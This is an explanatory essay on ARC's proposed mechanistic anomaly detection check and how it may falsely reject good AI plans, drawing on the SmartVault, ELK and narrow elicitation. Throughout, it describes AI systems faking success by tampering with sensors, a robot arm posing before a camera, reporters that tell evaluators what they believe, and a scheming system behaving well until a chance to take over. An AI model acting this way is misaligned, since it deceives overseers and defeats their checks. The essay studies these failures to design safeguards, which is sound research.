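# The capability cost of rejecting AI plans that succeed through unfamiliar mechanisms

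## What the check does and why it can reject good plans

The familiar-mechanism check is a proposed safety test for AI systems that make plans. Its users first gather trusted examples, in which the outcome looked good and was good, and work out why the AI system forecast a good-looking outcome in them. They then accept a new plan only if its good-looking outcome comes about in the same way. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend. ARC calls the wider research programme mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces for reasons not seen in the trusted examples.

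The check is meant to reject plans that make the sensors show a success that has not happened. Because it tests whether a plan is familiar, it may also reject plans that are new but good. The capability cost of the check is the useful action people lose when it rejects those plans.

### The SmartVault

Most discussion of the problem uses the same imaginary example, the SmartVault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The SmartVault is a vault that holds a diamond and has many sensors, as well as actuators that can move, lock or block things. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work all the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner hands the controls to an AI system.

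The system has two main parts, a predictor and a planner. The predictor is a learned model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. The planner searches over many sequences and picks the one with the highest-rated forecast. People watch forecast videos and rate them, and another model learns to reproduce their ratings so that the search can run without people.

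A person could follow some of the action sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated, and for those a person can judge only the forecast video. The complicated plans are also the reason to want such a system, since a vault limited to plans its owner could follow would protect the diamond little better than the owner would.

The weakness is that the rating depends only on the video. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest defence has a 90% chance of producing a video that shows the diamond, while a screen placed in front of the camera with a picture of the diamond has a 99% chance. The planner will choose the screen, even if no part of the system has any intent to deceive. The harder it is to stop real thieves, the more often sensor tampering will be the more reliable way to get a good video.

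A much cruder system has already produced something similar. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman (2023) recalls an OpenAI experiment in which researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

A second camera at another angle would have defeated that trick, and Christiano and colleagues think that using many independent sensors is a good idea. But they don't want to rely on sensors, because adding more may stop helping once the plans become sophisticated enough. An owner who must keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI system is in an unstable position anyway. A human inspector sent into the room has the same weakness as a sensor, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

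### Why human answers may not fix it

If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere, but the owner can't access that information. ARC calls the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

The obvious approach is to add a second output, called a "reporter", to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the correct answers during training, but they can do this reliably only in easy cases, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and anyone can see what it is doing. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in every easy case will also do so in hard ones.

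Two different reporters would have that perfect record. The "direct translator" uses the predictor's internal model of the world. If the predictor tracks what sits at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into an answer like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The "human simulator" uses only the actions and the forecast video, and computes what a person would conclude from them. In the easy cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. When a plan involves tampering that no person could spot, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports a safe diamond, so an owner relying on the human simulator still wouldn't learn of the theft. Christiano and colleagues see no clear reason why training would produce one reporter rather than the other. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, the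 human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

They also looked for better training data to break the tie. Someone who had devised the tampering could label it correctly even where an onlooker would miss it, and AI assistants could teach the labellers more about how the world works. Both measures let people answer more questions, but they still leave room for an improved simulator that reproduces what the best-informed person would conclude and fails on whatever that person doesn't understand.

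*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this worry as a theorem. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in at least one situation outside it, and that the training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training. It proves that such a method may produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that a system can learn, then every optimal system gives the answers the evaluator would believe.

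The first result uses the word "may" because the theorem rules out a guarantee without estimating how often training would go wrong. Real training methods probably do favour some solutions over others. The theorem also applies only to methods that depend on a system's behaviour, so it doesn't cover the familiar-mechanism check, which examines the computation behind that behaviour.

### How the check works

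In 2021 ARC already had a rough notion of looking at the "reasons" behind a model's answers. Within a year this had become nearly all of its work on the problem, and in November 2022 Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, described the approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Applied to the vault, it goes like this:

1. Collect trusted cases. These are situations in which the diamond appeared to stay in the vault and, as far as anyone can establish, did stay there. The predictor must also forecast them reasonably well.
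2. Find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in those cases.
3. Take a new plan whose forecast also shows the diamond, and test whether the same explanation still accounts for the forecast.
4. Accept the plan if it does. If it doesn't, assume that the diamond may appear safe for an abnormal reason, and choose another plan.

The second step is to explain how the predictor produces a forecast that shows a diamond staying put. This pattern is very specific, because millions of pixels have to come out right, several cameras have to show the same object, and the object has to stay the same from frame to frame. Christiano takes the finished model as a fixed set of numbers and asks how this particular computation, on these particular inputs, produces the pattern. He sets aside the explanation that the developers trained the predictor on real footage, in which diamonds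 stay where they are.

The explanation will consist of one or more mechanisms, which are the ways the predictor's computation produces the result. The mechanism might be little more than a built-in rule that objects persist, or, in a predictor that simulates physics in detail, it might involve light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. People don't need to be able to read the mechanisms, because the check only has to compare the explanation with what happens in the new case.

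To illustrate the comparison in the third step, Christiano imagines a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the old explanation, which relied on the atoms staying in place, no longer applies. The picture now looks the same because somebody studied the diamond and built an object to match. If a robber instead feeds false images to the camera, the explanation fails at a different point, because the camera is no longer picking up light from the diamond. Even an atom-perfect replica would fail the test. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to alter it, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance, carefully engineered to leave everything looking the same. Christiano suggests that if an action really did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could fairly define that action as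 not stealing the diamond.

Let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in situation *x*, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new situation *x*\*, the check determines how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that already explain the variation among the trusted cases, and how much comes from new ones. A separate setting, the tolerance, controls how much of the trusted behaviour the explanation may leave out. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but this check can pass a strange-looking input if the predictor handles it in the usual way, and can reject an ordinary-looking one if the predictor handles it in a new way.

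Neyman describes the test in more practical terms. It finds the features of the model's internal activity that explain its success on the trusted cases, then uses only those features to predict its result on the new case. If they are enough to predict the good result, nothing anomalous has happened. If they aren't, something else contributed, and the check flags the case. He also explains that looking for unusual internal activity in general is inadequate because, at least in its naive form, that method gives every direction of variation equal weight, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others.

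All of this depends on a definition of "explanation", and ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe it as reasoning that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection and that, unlike a proof, further arguments can always overturn. The paper leaves open whether any formal procedure can accept the sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

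### Three ways for a diamond to look safe

So far every departure from the normal explanation has been a theft, which makes the check look better than it is. Christiano's own appendix to the post supplies the awkward case. In a simplified causal picture of the vault, the diamond can appear safe in three ways:

1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Somebody tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
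3. Somebody tampers with the sensors, so that they show a diamond whether or not it is there.

The owner is happy with a quiet night or a clever defence and wants to block sensor tampering. Christiano believes that the check can probably tell a clever defence from sensor tampering, but that the anomaly detection "may work too well" and also tell a clever defence from a quiet night. Suppose that the trusted cases contain no robbery attempts. The explanation drawn from them is then roughly that nobody disturbed the diamond, so it stayed put and the camera showed it. Now a thief arrives, and the planner finds actions that would trap the thief at the door. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show the diamond, and the diamond really would be safe. But the forecast depends on the trap, which isn't part of the explanation, so the plan fails the test just as a plan to fool the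 camera would.

A benign novel plan is one that achieves an outcome that is actually good through a mechanism absent from the trusted cases, and blocking it is a false rejection. This can happen even if the predictor models the trap perfectly and the explanation accurately describes the trusted cases. The check measures how far a plan's mechanism departs from those cases, which does not indicate whether the departure is good or bad.

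The owner could add some foiled robberies to the trusted cases, which would help with this example. But a case can be included only if people can establish that the diamond was really safe, which is easy for an uneventful night and hard for a defence too complicated to follow. The trusted cases will therefore tend to include too few of the very plans that make the system worth having. One foiled robbery also may not cover many others. If the trusted cases include a trapped thief with a drill, whether the explanation covers a thief with a different drill, or one who comes through the floor, depends on how finely it distinguishes between mechanisms.

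The harm from a false rejection depends on which other plans are available. If a familiar plan would protect the diamond nearly as well, the owner loses very little. If the thief is already inside and every plan that protects the diamond involves an unfamiliar defence, the check blocks them all and the owner loses the diamond. Christiano regarded this as a more severe problem than the occasional false alarm on an ordinary case, and he sketched a possible fix that uses the agreement between two sensors.

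Nobody can yet run the check on a system like the SmartVault to see how often this would happen, because no general algorithm for it exists. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that it had no adequate notion of "explanation", and it still lacks one. Mike Winer, a researcher there, wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on the topic was mostly on hold. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, gave a reason in *Returning to ARC*. He wrote that the bottleneck is probably finding explanations for the behaviour of neural networks at all, and he put the odds that this is tractable at less than even.

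Experimental detectors exist for more limited versions of the task. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, gives a defender a trained network and a trusted set of normal examples. The defender uses influence functions, which here measure how far two examples depend on the same parts of the network, to judge whether a new output arises from the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. Such a detector needs a working measure of when two mechanisms are the same, and the choice of measure partly determines whether a clever defence counts as familiar.

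## Choosing which part of the causal story must be familiar

The plan to trap the thief fails the check because the trap changes an early part of the causal story. The last part, in which the camera picks up light from the diamond, stays the same. So the check's designers have to decide how much of the story it covers before they can ask how strict it should be.

### Three scopes

Mark Xu, an ARC researcher and co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, went through the options in a July 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He split the system into a policy, which corresponds to the planner, the predictor, and an evaluator that judges whether the forecast shows a diamond. Xu started by applying the check to all three parts together. When Filan objected, he dropped the policy, and he ended up wanting to check only a portion of what the other two compute. That gives three possible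 scopes:

1. **Reasoning, means and sensor link.** The check covers how the planner came to choose the plan, how the plan brings about the outcome, and how the sensors pick up that outcome.
2. **Means and sensor link.** The check takes the plan as given and covers everything that follows from it.
3. **Sensor link alone.** The check takes the state of the world as given and covers only how that state produces the sensor readings.

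If the plan is to build a wall, the reasoning is the search that produced the plan, the means is the wall stopping a robber, and the sensor link is the light travelling from the diamond to the camera. Whichever of these parts the check covers, it examines a forecast made before the AI system acts. Filan first thought Xu meant it would examine the real sensor readings afterward, which would be too late if the system had just killed everyone.

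### Checking the planner's reasoning

The reason to include the planner is that it might behave well only until it has an opportunity not to. Filan imagined a system that decides every morning to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Suppose the trusted cases stop at day 40. Xu answered that any explanation of the good behaviour in those cases must include the fact that the system's test of the date always gave the same result. On day 50 the test gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds and the check flags the plan, even if nobody can see what is wrong with it.

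But the same rule also flags harmless changes. As Xu pointed out, a system whose trusted cases all predate 2023 might trigger the check just by reading a date in 2024.

New situations cause more trouble than new dates. Filan brought up the then-recent brief mutiny in Russia. Xu thought that an AI journalist could report on it much as it reports on anything else, just as a system that has learned to add can add larger numbers than it has seen before. Filan then asked about an AI system in charge of the Russian military command, which would have to work out what to do when part of its own army turned on it, a problem it had never faced.

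The designers could describe the reasoning more loosely, so that handling a mutiny counts as the same kind of thinking as handling a supply shortage. Filan objected that a description that loose may also cover a system that has been waiting for a chance to take over and now has one. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, makes a similar argument in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). If "the usual reason" is defined narrowly, the check raises false alarms whenever circumstances change. If it is defined broadly, a scheming system that finally betrays its users is still acting for its usual reason, because it has always done whatever best served its long-term power, and until then that meant behaving well. Matolcsi adds that such a system may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in the trusted cases, which would make the betrayal look even less new.

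Filan accepts that there may be a way to draw the line, but he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one. Xu called the objection "extremely valid" and responded by narrowing the scope.

### Checking how the plan works

Xu's standard example is a meteor on course to kill everyone on Earth. People would want the AI system to do something extraordinary to deflect it, but not to use the meteor as a distraction to start a rebellion. Filan couldn't see what definition of a reasoning mechanism would permit the first and forbid the second.

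With the planner left out, the definition no longer has to account for how unusual the search for the plan was. The developers give the proposed plan to the predictor and the evaluator and examine why they forecast a good outcome.

Leaving the planner out of the causal story helps only with plans that work in a familiar way but come from unfamiliar reasoning, such as an ordinary wall that the planner found by a new kind of search. It doesn't help much in Filan's next example, where the devil appears and announces that the only way to keep the diamond is to beat him at chess. The planner has never thought about chess before, and leaving out its reasoning removes that novelty, but the game is still part of how the plan works. The diamond now stays put because the devil lost a game, rather than because walls kept robbers out, as in the trusted cases. Xu agreed that this was probably a different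 mechanism.

Matolcsi gives an example closer to the vault. A robber sends in a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI system builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's so that the diamond drops back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary could be drawn that includes this in the usual explanation but still treats sensor tampering as an anomaly. By his account, his former colleagues agreed that a check based only on examples would sometimes reject good plans like this one. They expected this to happen only in fairly outlandish cases, whereas he expected constant false alarms. But he wasn't sure the disagreement meant much when nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

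### When the means ought to be new

Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, argued that in the typical important case, we want something to happen for unusual reasons. The vault is a misleading example because its owner only wants to preserve something that already exists. Someone who asks an AI system for a safe cancer cure wants something nobody has yet produced. The trusted cases can't include a patient recovering in the normal way from a cancer that no treatment cures, and any positive examples that do exist will be recognisably different from a recovery the new cure produces.

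This objection seems decisive if the check covers the means. The check would then reject a drug that only hid the symptoms, but it would also reject every drug that worked.

Vaniver also saw a possible way out, since there is something like a normal reason for a healthy patient to be judged healthy. Christiano replied that he wants the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't want the patient to remain healthy for the normal reason. The trusted cases can include plenty of healthy people, even if none has recovered from this disease. The check could then accept a drug with completely new chemistry and still reject a plan to show the doctors old footage of the patient.

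Vaniver doubted that this would apply to designing something like a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. Nobody has seen a working one, so it is less clear what the familiar outcome would be. Christiano didn't address that example in his reply. He said he was more confident in the choice of research problem than in his particular strategy for allowing new means. He thought the problem was hard enough to be worth solving even without new circumstances, and that researchers were unlikely to make much progress on the harder version before solving the simpler one.

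### "For the normal reason" and "for any reason"

In Xu's formulation of the same idea, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", but it may be in the vault "for any reason". The check would ignore how the diamond came to be where it is and examine only how it comes to appear on camera. The diamond stands for people who are alive, healthy and happy, so the AI system could build a new kind of meteor shield, win at chess or fight a sophisticated military campaign on their behalf, provided that the cameras showed them alive because they were alive.

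The table applies the three scopes to four plans. It assumes that the trusted cases contain healthy people and diamonds protected by walls, all seen through working cameras, and that the check works as intended. The verdicts follow from the scopes' definitions, not from any experiment.

| Plan | Reasoning, means and sensor link | Means and sensor link | Sensor link alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall that keeps out a robber | Accepted if the planner found it in the usual way | Accepted | Accepted |
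| A shield that deflects a meteor | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| A new drug that cures a patient | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| A false picture fed to the camera | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The owner wants to block only the false picture here, and all three scopes block it. Checking only the sensor link also lets the shield and the drug through, so the owner loses no capability on these four plans.

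That result depends partly on the choice of plans, because none of the good ones changes the sensors. Filan considered good plans that do. He imagined that the sensors included two people who watch the camera feeds and report whether humanity is flourishing. A good AI system might stop those two from falling ill, give them stimulants, or help them notice small problems. Each of these would make their reports more accurate, and so would change the sensor link. He suggested that almost any good thing an AI system does could end up improving some sensor, since more reliable electronics and better human thinking both would.

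Xu wasn't sure what the check would do in such cases. As a baseline, he described a world in which AI systems protect people from meteors and from other AI systems while people do the hard work of improving the sensors. People could ask an AI system for raw materials such as iron, because iron has appeared in front of them before and the system could supply it for the normal reason. He was less sure how they could ask for a better camera. If they added a sixth camera to an existing five, the system would by default ignore the new one when choosing plans until they provided a new set of trusted cases that included it.

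So even the narrowest scope may still reject some good plans. How many depends on what counts as a sensor. If the only sensors are cameras in a vault, very few useful plans will affect them, but if human judgement also counts, a drug that helps patients think more clearly or a better way of training doctors might be rejected.

### Finding the sensor link inside a trained model

A diagram of the vault shows the sensor link as an arrow from the diamond to the camera. The links in a trained neural network are unlabelled, so a person or an algorithm must find this one before the narrowest scope can be used.

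Filan raised a version of the difficulty as soon as Xu proposed to leave out the planner. If the developers train one large network to do everything, they first have to find the part that plans and the part that evaluates, which looks much like the problem of finding mechanisms that the check was supposed to solve. Otherwise they have to build the system in separate parts from the start. Xu said he had neither option in mind, and that the developers could use an external evaluator as long as its predictions were as good as the ones the planner relied on internally. He had no way to establish that they were, and he didn't find this particular hope very plausible. He generally assumed an unrealistically tidy network, worked out what the check ought to do there, and left real networks for later.

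Christiano's version avoids this problem by assuming that its planner is a search that runs outside the predictor. Some agents learn to act directly, without an explicit model of the consequences. For those, his best guess was to train an additional output that answers questions about what the agent's plan might lead to, and then use the check to keep the answers honest. He said he hadn't thought about that case as much.

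Even with a perfectly separate predictor, we still have to choose where the check starts. The predictor computes both whether the diamond is in the vault and whether it appears on camera, and the check has to start between the two. If it starts too early, it covers how the diamond was protected and rejects the meteor shield again. If it starts too late, for example when light enters the lens, a glass copy on the pedestal passes, because the camera records light from the copy just as it would from a diamond. Xu counted a smuggled-in fake as an abnormal reason for a diamond to appear, so the sensor link has to begin with the diamond itself.

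The atom-perfect replica is a harder case. The full check rejects it because of the swap. The narrowest scope might let it through, because the swap is part of how the object got into the vault, which that scope leaves out by design. Narrowing the check therefore removes some protection along with the false rejections.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes in the appendix to its post that the problem looks unfixable with only one sensor. A check that defines "the diamond is safe" as the normal reason for that sensor to fire cannot distinguish one part of the causal path from another. The proposed remedy is to look for the point where the causal histories of two sensors meet. The verdicts in the table's last column all depend on something like this working, and Xu thought the main risk was that the distinction between the normal reason and any reason "might just not make any sense".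 In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano still believed that explanations would help developers define goals by the causes of what they observe, but he said that ARC hadn't spent much time on the idea recently.

The narrowest scope also requires an honest predictor. Filan pointed out that a network its developers call a predictor might have aims of its own and be trying to fool them. Xu replied that a benign predictor was the simplest setting to think about, though unrealistic in various cases. Leaving out the planner therefore doesn't remove the concern about the system that waits for day 50, because the predictor could be waiting too.

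### Could the old explanation still fit after a theft?

Ramana Kumar, who also commented on Christiano's post, worried about the opposite error from rejecting too much, that the check might accept a theft. He noted that the trusted cases have two kinds of explanation. The everyday explanation is that there was a diamond in the vault and the cameras were working. The other traces how the network's internal quantities combine to produce the forecast. The check uses only the network explanation, while the owner cares about the everyday one.

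The network explanation and the everyday one agree on the trusted cases, but they might disagree on others. A group of components that seems to represent the fact that objects persist might only behave that way on familiar inputs. Or the network might have a concept that resembles "diamond" but isn't one that people would accept. In a robbery, the network explanation could then still hold when the everyday one was false, and the check would approve the plan. This worry matters most at the narrowest scope, where the check covers only the sensor link and can detect a theft only if the theft disturbs that link. A check that covers the whole causal story has more chances to detect the theft.

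Christiano first replied that the check considers every explanation of the trusted cases, meaning every selection of mechanisms that is enough to account for them. It accepts the new plan only if all of these explanations also account for the new forecast. An explanation that covers both the trusted cases and the theft therefore does no harm, as long as another covers the trusted cases but not the theft.

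An example from a third commenter, Vikrant Varma, shows how this is meant to work. Suppose the predictor is deceptive, and its answers on the trusted cases depend on a decision about whether to tell the truth. It always decides to tell the truth in those cases, so an explanation that replaces the decision with the fixed value "tell the truth" accounts for its answers equally well. When the predictor eventually decides to lie, that explanation can't account for its answer, and the check flags it.

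Christiano also asked for a concrete story explaining what happens in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and what sort of computation would handle that event and an ordinary quiet night in the same way. The predictor could be as alien as anyone liked, provided that it produced the appearance of stable diamonds. He excluded only cases in which it was wrong about what the cameras would show, because developers can correct those with more training data. He couldn't construct an example and tentatively thought that none exists.

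Requiring every adequate explanation to fit makes the check safer, but it also makes good plans easier to reject. If a good plan relies on something the trusted cases don't need, some selection of mechanisms will leave it out, and the plan will fail the check. Christiano acknowledged this tension when he said that the check might consider all possible explanations if it could do so without introducing false positives. At the narrowest scope, the requirement applies only to the sensor link, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a meteor shield that dimmed the sun might change how every outdoor camera records people.

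Kumar then objected, more basically, that nothing could count as evidence against the approach. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation for its forecast still applies. But if knowing means that the theft helps produce the forecast, the usual explanation can't apply, and counterexamples are impossible by definition. Christiano disagreed, saying that researchers could look for a case where people would judge that a model distinguishes two mechanisms although no explanation separates them. They could also ask directly whether training might produce a system that carries out a coherent plan to tamper with sensors even though no such explanation exists. If they ever got the method working, they could test it on real networks with known cases of tampering.

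The nearest thing to a counterexample comes from number theory, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. The Fermat test quickly checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a smaller number *a* at random and checks whether *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because subtracting one from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

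Suppose someone has only the Fermat test and searches for a large number that passes it and also has some other property. If the property is rare among primes, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a forecast of smiling faces on camera, a prime to a world in which the people are really happy, and a Carmichael number to sensor tampering. A predictor that resembled the Fermat test would predict the camera image correctly in both cases without computing anything that distinguished them, so no choice of scope would help.

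Prime numbers are not a true counterexample, because better tests exist. One checks for numbers whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. If *n* is prime, the only such numbers below it are 1 and *n* − 1, so 561 must be composite, because 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. However, mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found the stronger ones in the 1970s, and ARC knew of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a stronger one. A learned predictor might likewise be limited to the weaker kind of test.

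Christiano guessed that there was perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, the familiar-mechanism check would fail, and so would training a reporter to answer honestly and inspecting the network by hand, because all three need an efficient way to recognise tampering, which might not exist. Developers would then have to exploit some other feature of tampering, for instance by hardening the sensors until faking a good outcome is more difficult than achieving it.

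## Deciding whether familiar outcomes are enough: the narrow-elicitation bet

A check that covers only the sensor link lets an AI system protect people by any means, provided that they appear on camera for the ordinary reason, which is that they are really there. It therefore allows unfamiliar methods but still requires a familiar outcome. The owner loses little if nearly everything worth asking of a powerful AI system is a familiar outcome, such as people staying alive and well, but loses a great deal if many of the best outcomes would be as new as the methods behind them.

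Christiano and colleagues bet on familiar outcomes in the appendices to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, about a year before the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the familiar-mechanism check. Christiano reread the appendices in 2022 and commented under his ARC post that the check had ended up quite similar to them. ARC had first looked for simple methods that would avoid the philosophical problems, but had since "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

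### What people would need to ask

The appendices first limit which questions an AI system has to answer honestly. Under narrow elicitation, a question counts only if it already means something to the person asking it and the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. "Is the diamond still in the vault?" meets both conditions, but "How good are the consequences of this plan?" doesn't, because judging a plan's distant effects might require people to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally, and they may not have the concepts for that yet. The system also doesn't have to report events that people have no way of asking about.

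The argument that narrow answers are enough has two premises. The first is that if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. The second is that in a future that is going well, it is clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy. Any doubt about this would mean something had already gone wrong, so the system never needs to be right about borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but they would have started with the narrow problem even if those answers were not enough.

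The premise about doubt looks like the weaker one, because some good futures may also be unclear. Suppose doctors gradually replace a patient's failing brain tissue with an artificial substitute, and the patient feels well and remembers everything. People would disagree about whether this was a cure or a slow death, so a system that treats every unclear case as a failure would refuse the treatment. The premise might only delay the treatment until a later, wiser generation can approve it, but for a patient who is ill now, the delay could be as bad as a refusal.

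Even the clear questions cover more than they seem to, because the appendices require an account of what caused people to look safe. In the expected history, the AI system met people's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded them. The appendices list other histories that would produce the same pictures. The camera may be pointing at a moving image of a person. The figures in the room may be automata, or actors trained to seem happy. The original people may still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In all of these cases, the scene looks normal only because somebody deliberately made it look that way. For example, a moving image could show almost anything, so somebody must have chosen to make it show a family at dinner.

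The system wouldn't have to describe what had happened, and could attribute the scene to chance, as long as it didn't claim that ordinary people were leading ordinary lives. But light travels from an actor to the camera exactly as it does from anyone else. The familiar part of the story therefore has to include who the people are and what makes them behave as they do, or it won't catch the actors and the controlled neurons. That is more than the sensor link in the diamond example, and the more the familiar part includes, the greater the number of good plans that will disturb it.

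### Handing decisions to future selves

Narrow answers can't rank whole futures, so Christiano and colleagues use them for the smaller choice of whom to trust with later decisions. The AI system considers many possible actions and predicts a different world for each. The candidates are people in those worlds, usually versions of the user a day from now. The user asks what happened to each candidate over those 24 hours, and will probably prefer one who was fed to one who went hungry.

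Today's user, H₀, chooses the person they most trust, H₁, from a set of possible worlds. H₁ chooses H₂ from the same set, H₂ chooses H₃, and so on for a long time. Since H₁ doesn't exist yet, the system has to predict whom H₁ would choose. It then takes the action it predicts the last person in the sequence would like best. Nobody in the chain has to judge the far future until they are wise enough to do so, and any of them may hand over to another person or a machine they trust more than themselves. The scheme is only a sketch. For example, if the world involves chance, each person would have to choose between probability distributions over people, and it isn't settled how to combine the preferences of everyone in a distribution.

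According to the appendices, expecting an AI system to predict the opinions of people many steps down the chain is less absurd than it may sound, because the system needs to know almost nothing about those opinions. Whatever these people turn out to want, they will be unhappy if they have no power to bring it about. So the system can keep people safe, gather resources and influence useful for many purposes, and use them once people have decided what they want.

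The appendices call four further assumptions critical:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while the AI system pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for future people to work out what is good, and until then do only the basics by present moral views. Doing the basics must also be compatible with gaining resources and keeping people safe.
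- The AI system can reason about what people want and what future people will say, at a level at least as complex as the argument in the appendices.
- The people who take part are basically reasonable and can reason at that level too.

The assumption about waiting accepts some loss of capability from the start. The system postpones any plan that would produce something people can't yet evaluate, even if the result would have been wonderful.

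The chain could also go wrong through small errors. Suppose people hand over once a day for ten years, and each handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going seriously astray. Over 3,650 handovers, the chance of at least one such error is about 31%. Christiano and colleagues accept that errors may build up, but reply that people run this risk anyway, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That reply is fair as long as people living alongside powerful AI face the same sort of choices as before. If they face stranger choices, and more of them each day, the error rate could rise.

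The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't abandoned the idea. ARC's Mike Winer wrote in 2026 that he finds a local version most plausible, in which the AI system helps a user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. He also called this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expected that nobody would be able to test techniques for it for years. He lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional, but says ARC does need something to align the system to, in the form of a mathematically defined score for its behaviour. ARC would therefore still need this bet, or a replacement for it, even if it dropped the familiar-mechanism check.

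In 2026, a commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that anything so definite exists, because whether an employee did what a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, the effects on other people, and much else. The commenter agreed that developers can specify narrower properties, such as whether a system read data it shouldn't have, but thought that this leaves out the parts people care about most. Developers who use narrow elicitation leave those parts out on purpose, betting that they can address them later. The objection is strongest when they can't put them off, as with an AI system that has to interpret somebody's instructions every day.

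### Invisible machines and bad air

In the appendices, Christiano and colleagues accept some unfamiliar causes that are too fine-grained for people to think to ask about. Suppose tiny machines have got into Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says seven because a machine altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would accept an AI system's answer that the choice was random, because people have no better account of why someone says seven and know as little about the detailed chemistry of neurons as they do about the machines.

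Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. This time people can explain his answer by saying that he learned the fact and is inclined to answer honestly. If someone has replaced the relevant part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer, that explanation is plainly false. But the familiar explanation has to hold only at the level of detail people use when explaining things. So the owner might lose nothing if machines repaired Bob's liver cells, since most people's idea of a healthy person doesn't include how liver cells repair themselves. A doctor's idea might include this, however, and the same machines could then count as abnormal.

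In the miasma example, people's explanation is wrong. The overseers believe that bad air, or miasma, causes the flu, while the AI system has a model of viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If miasma is people's only explanation for that kind of pattern, the system should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern and "miasma" is their word for it. If a terrorist instead found the guest list and poisoned all ten, the pattern would be the same but its usual cause would be missing, so the system shouldn't blame miasma. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a serious failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague to settle many questions.

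This is mostly encouraging for the bet. People who believe in miasma can still recognise a healthy guest, so they could understand the outcome of a vaccine even if they couldn't understand how it worked. They would have more trouble judging whether the air was safe, because vaccination would have broken the link between bad air and illness. A new method can therefore make one familiar fact hard to interpret while leaving another unchanged.

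### An assembled strawberry

Suppose somebody tells an AI system to put a strawberry on a plate, and the system assembles one from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't require the system to know whether the object is a strawberry, since nobody has specified which arrangements of atoms count as one. They suggest asking how the object came to be that way. If somebody picked it, it grew on a strawberry plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant. Going back far enough, we reach a plant that was alive before the AI system did anything strange and was undoubtedly a strawberry plant.

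The assembled strawberry has no such trail. The best explanation people can understand may be that its atoms happened to come together in this shape, or that something beyond human understanding took place. If the system instead built the plant and gave it the right DNA, the same would be true of the plant. Christiano and colleagues hope to judge human thinking similarly, by tracing people's later conclusions back through an ordinary history.

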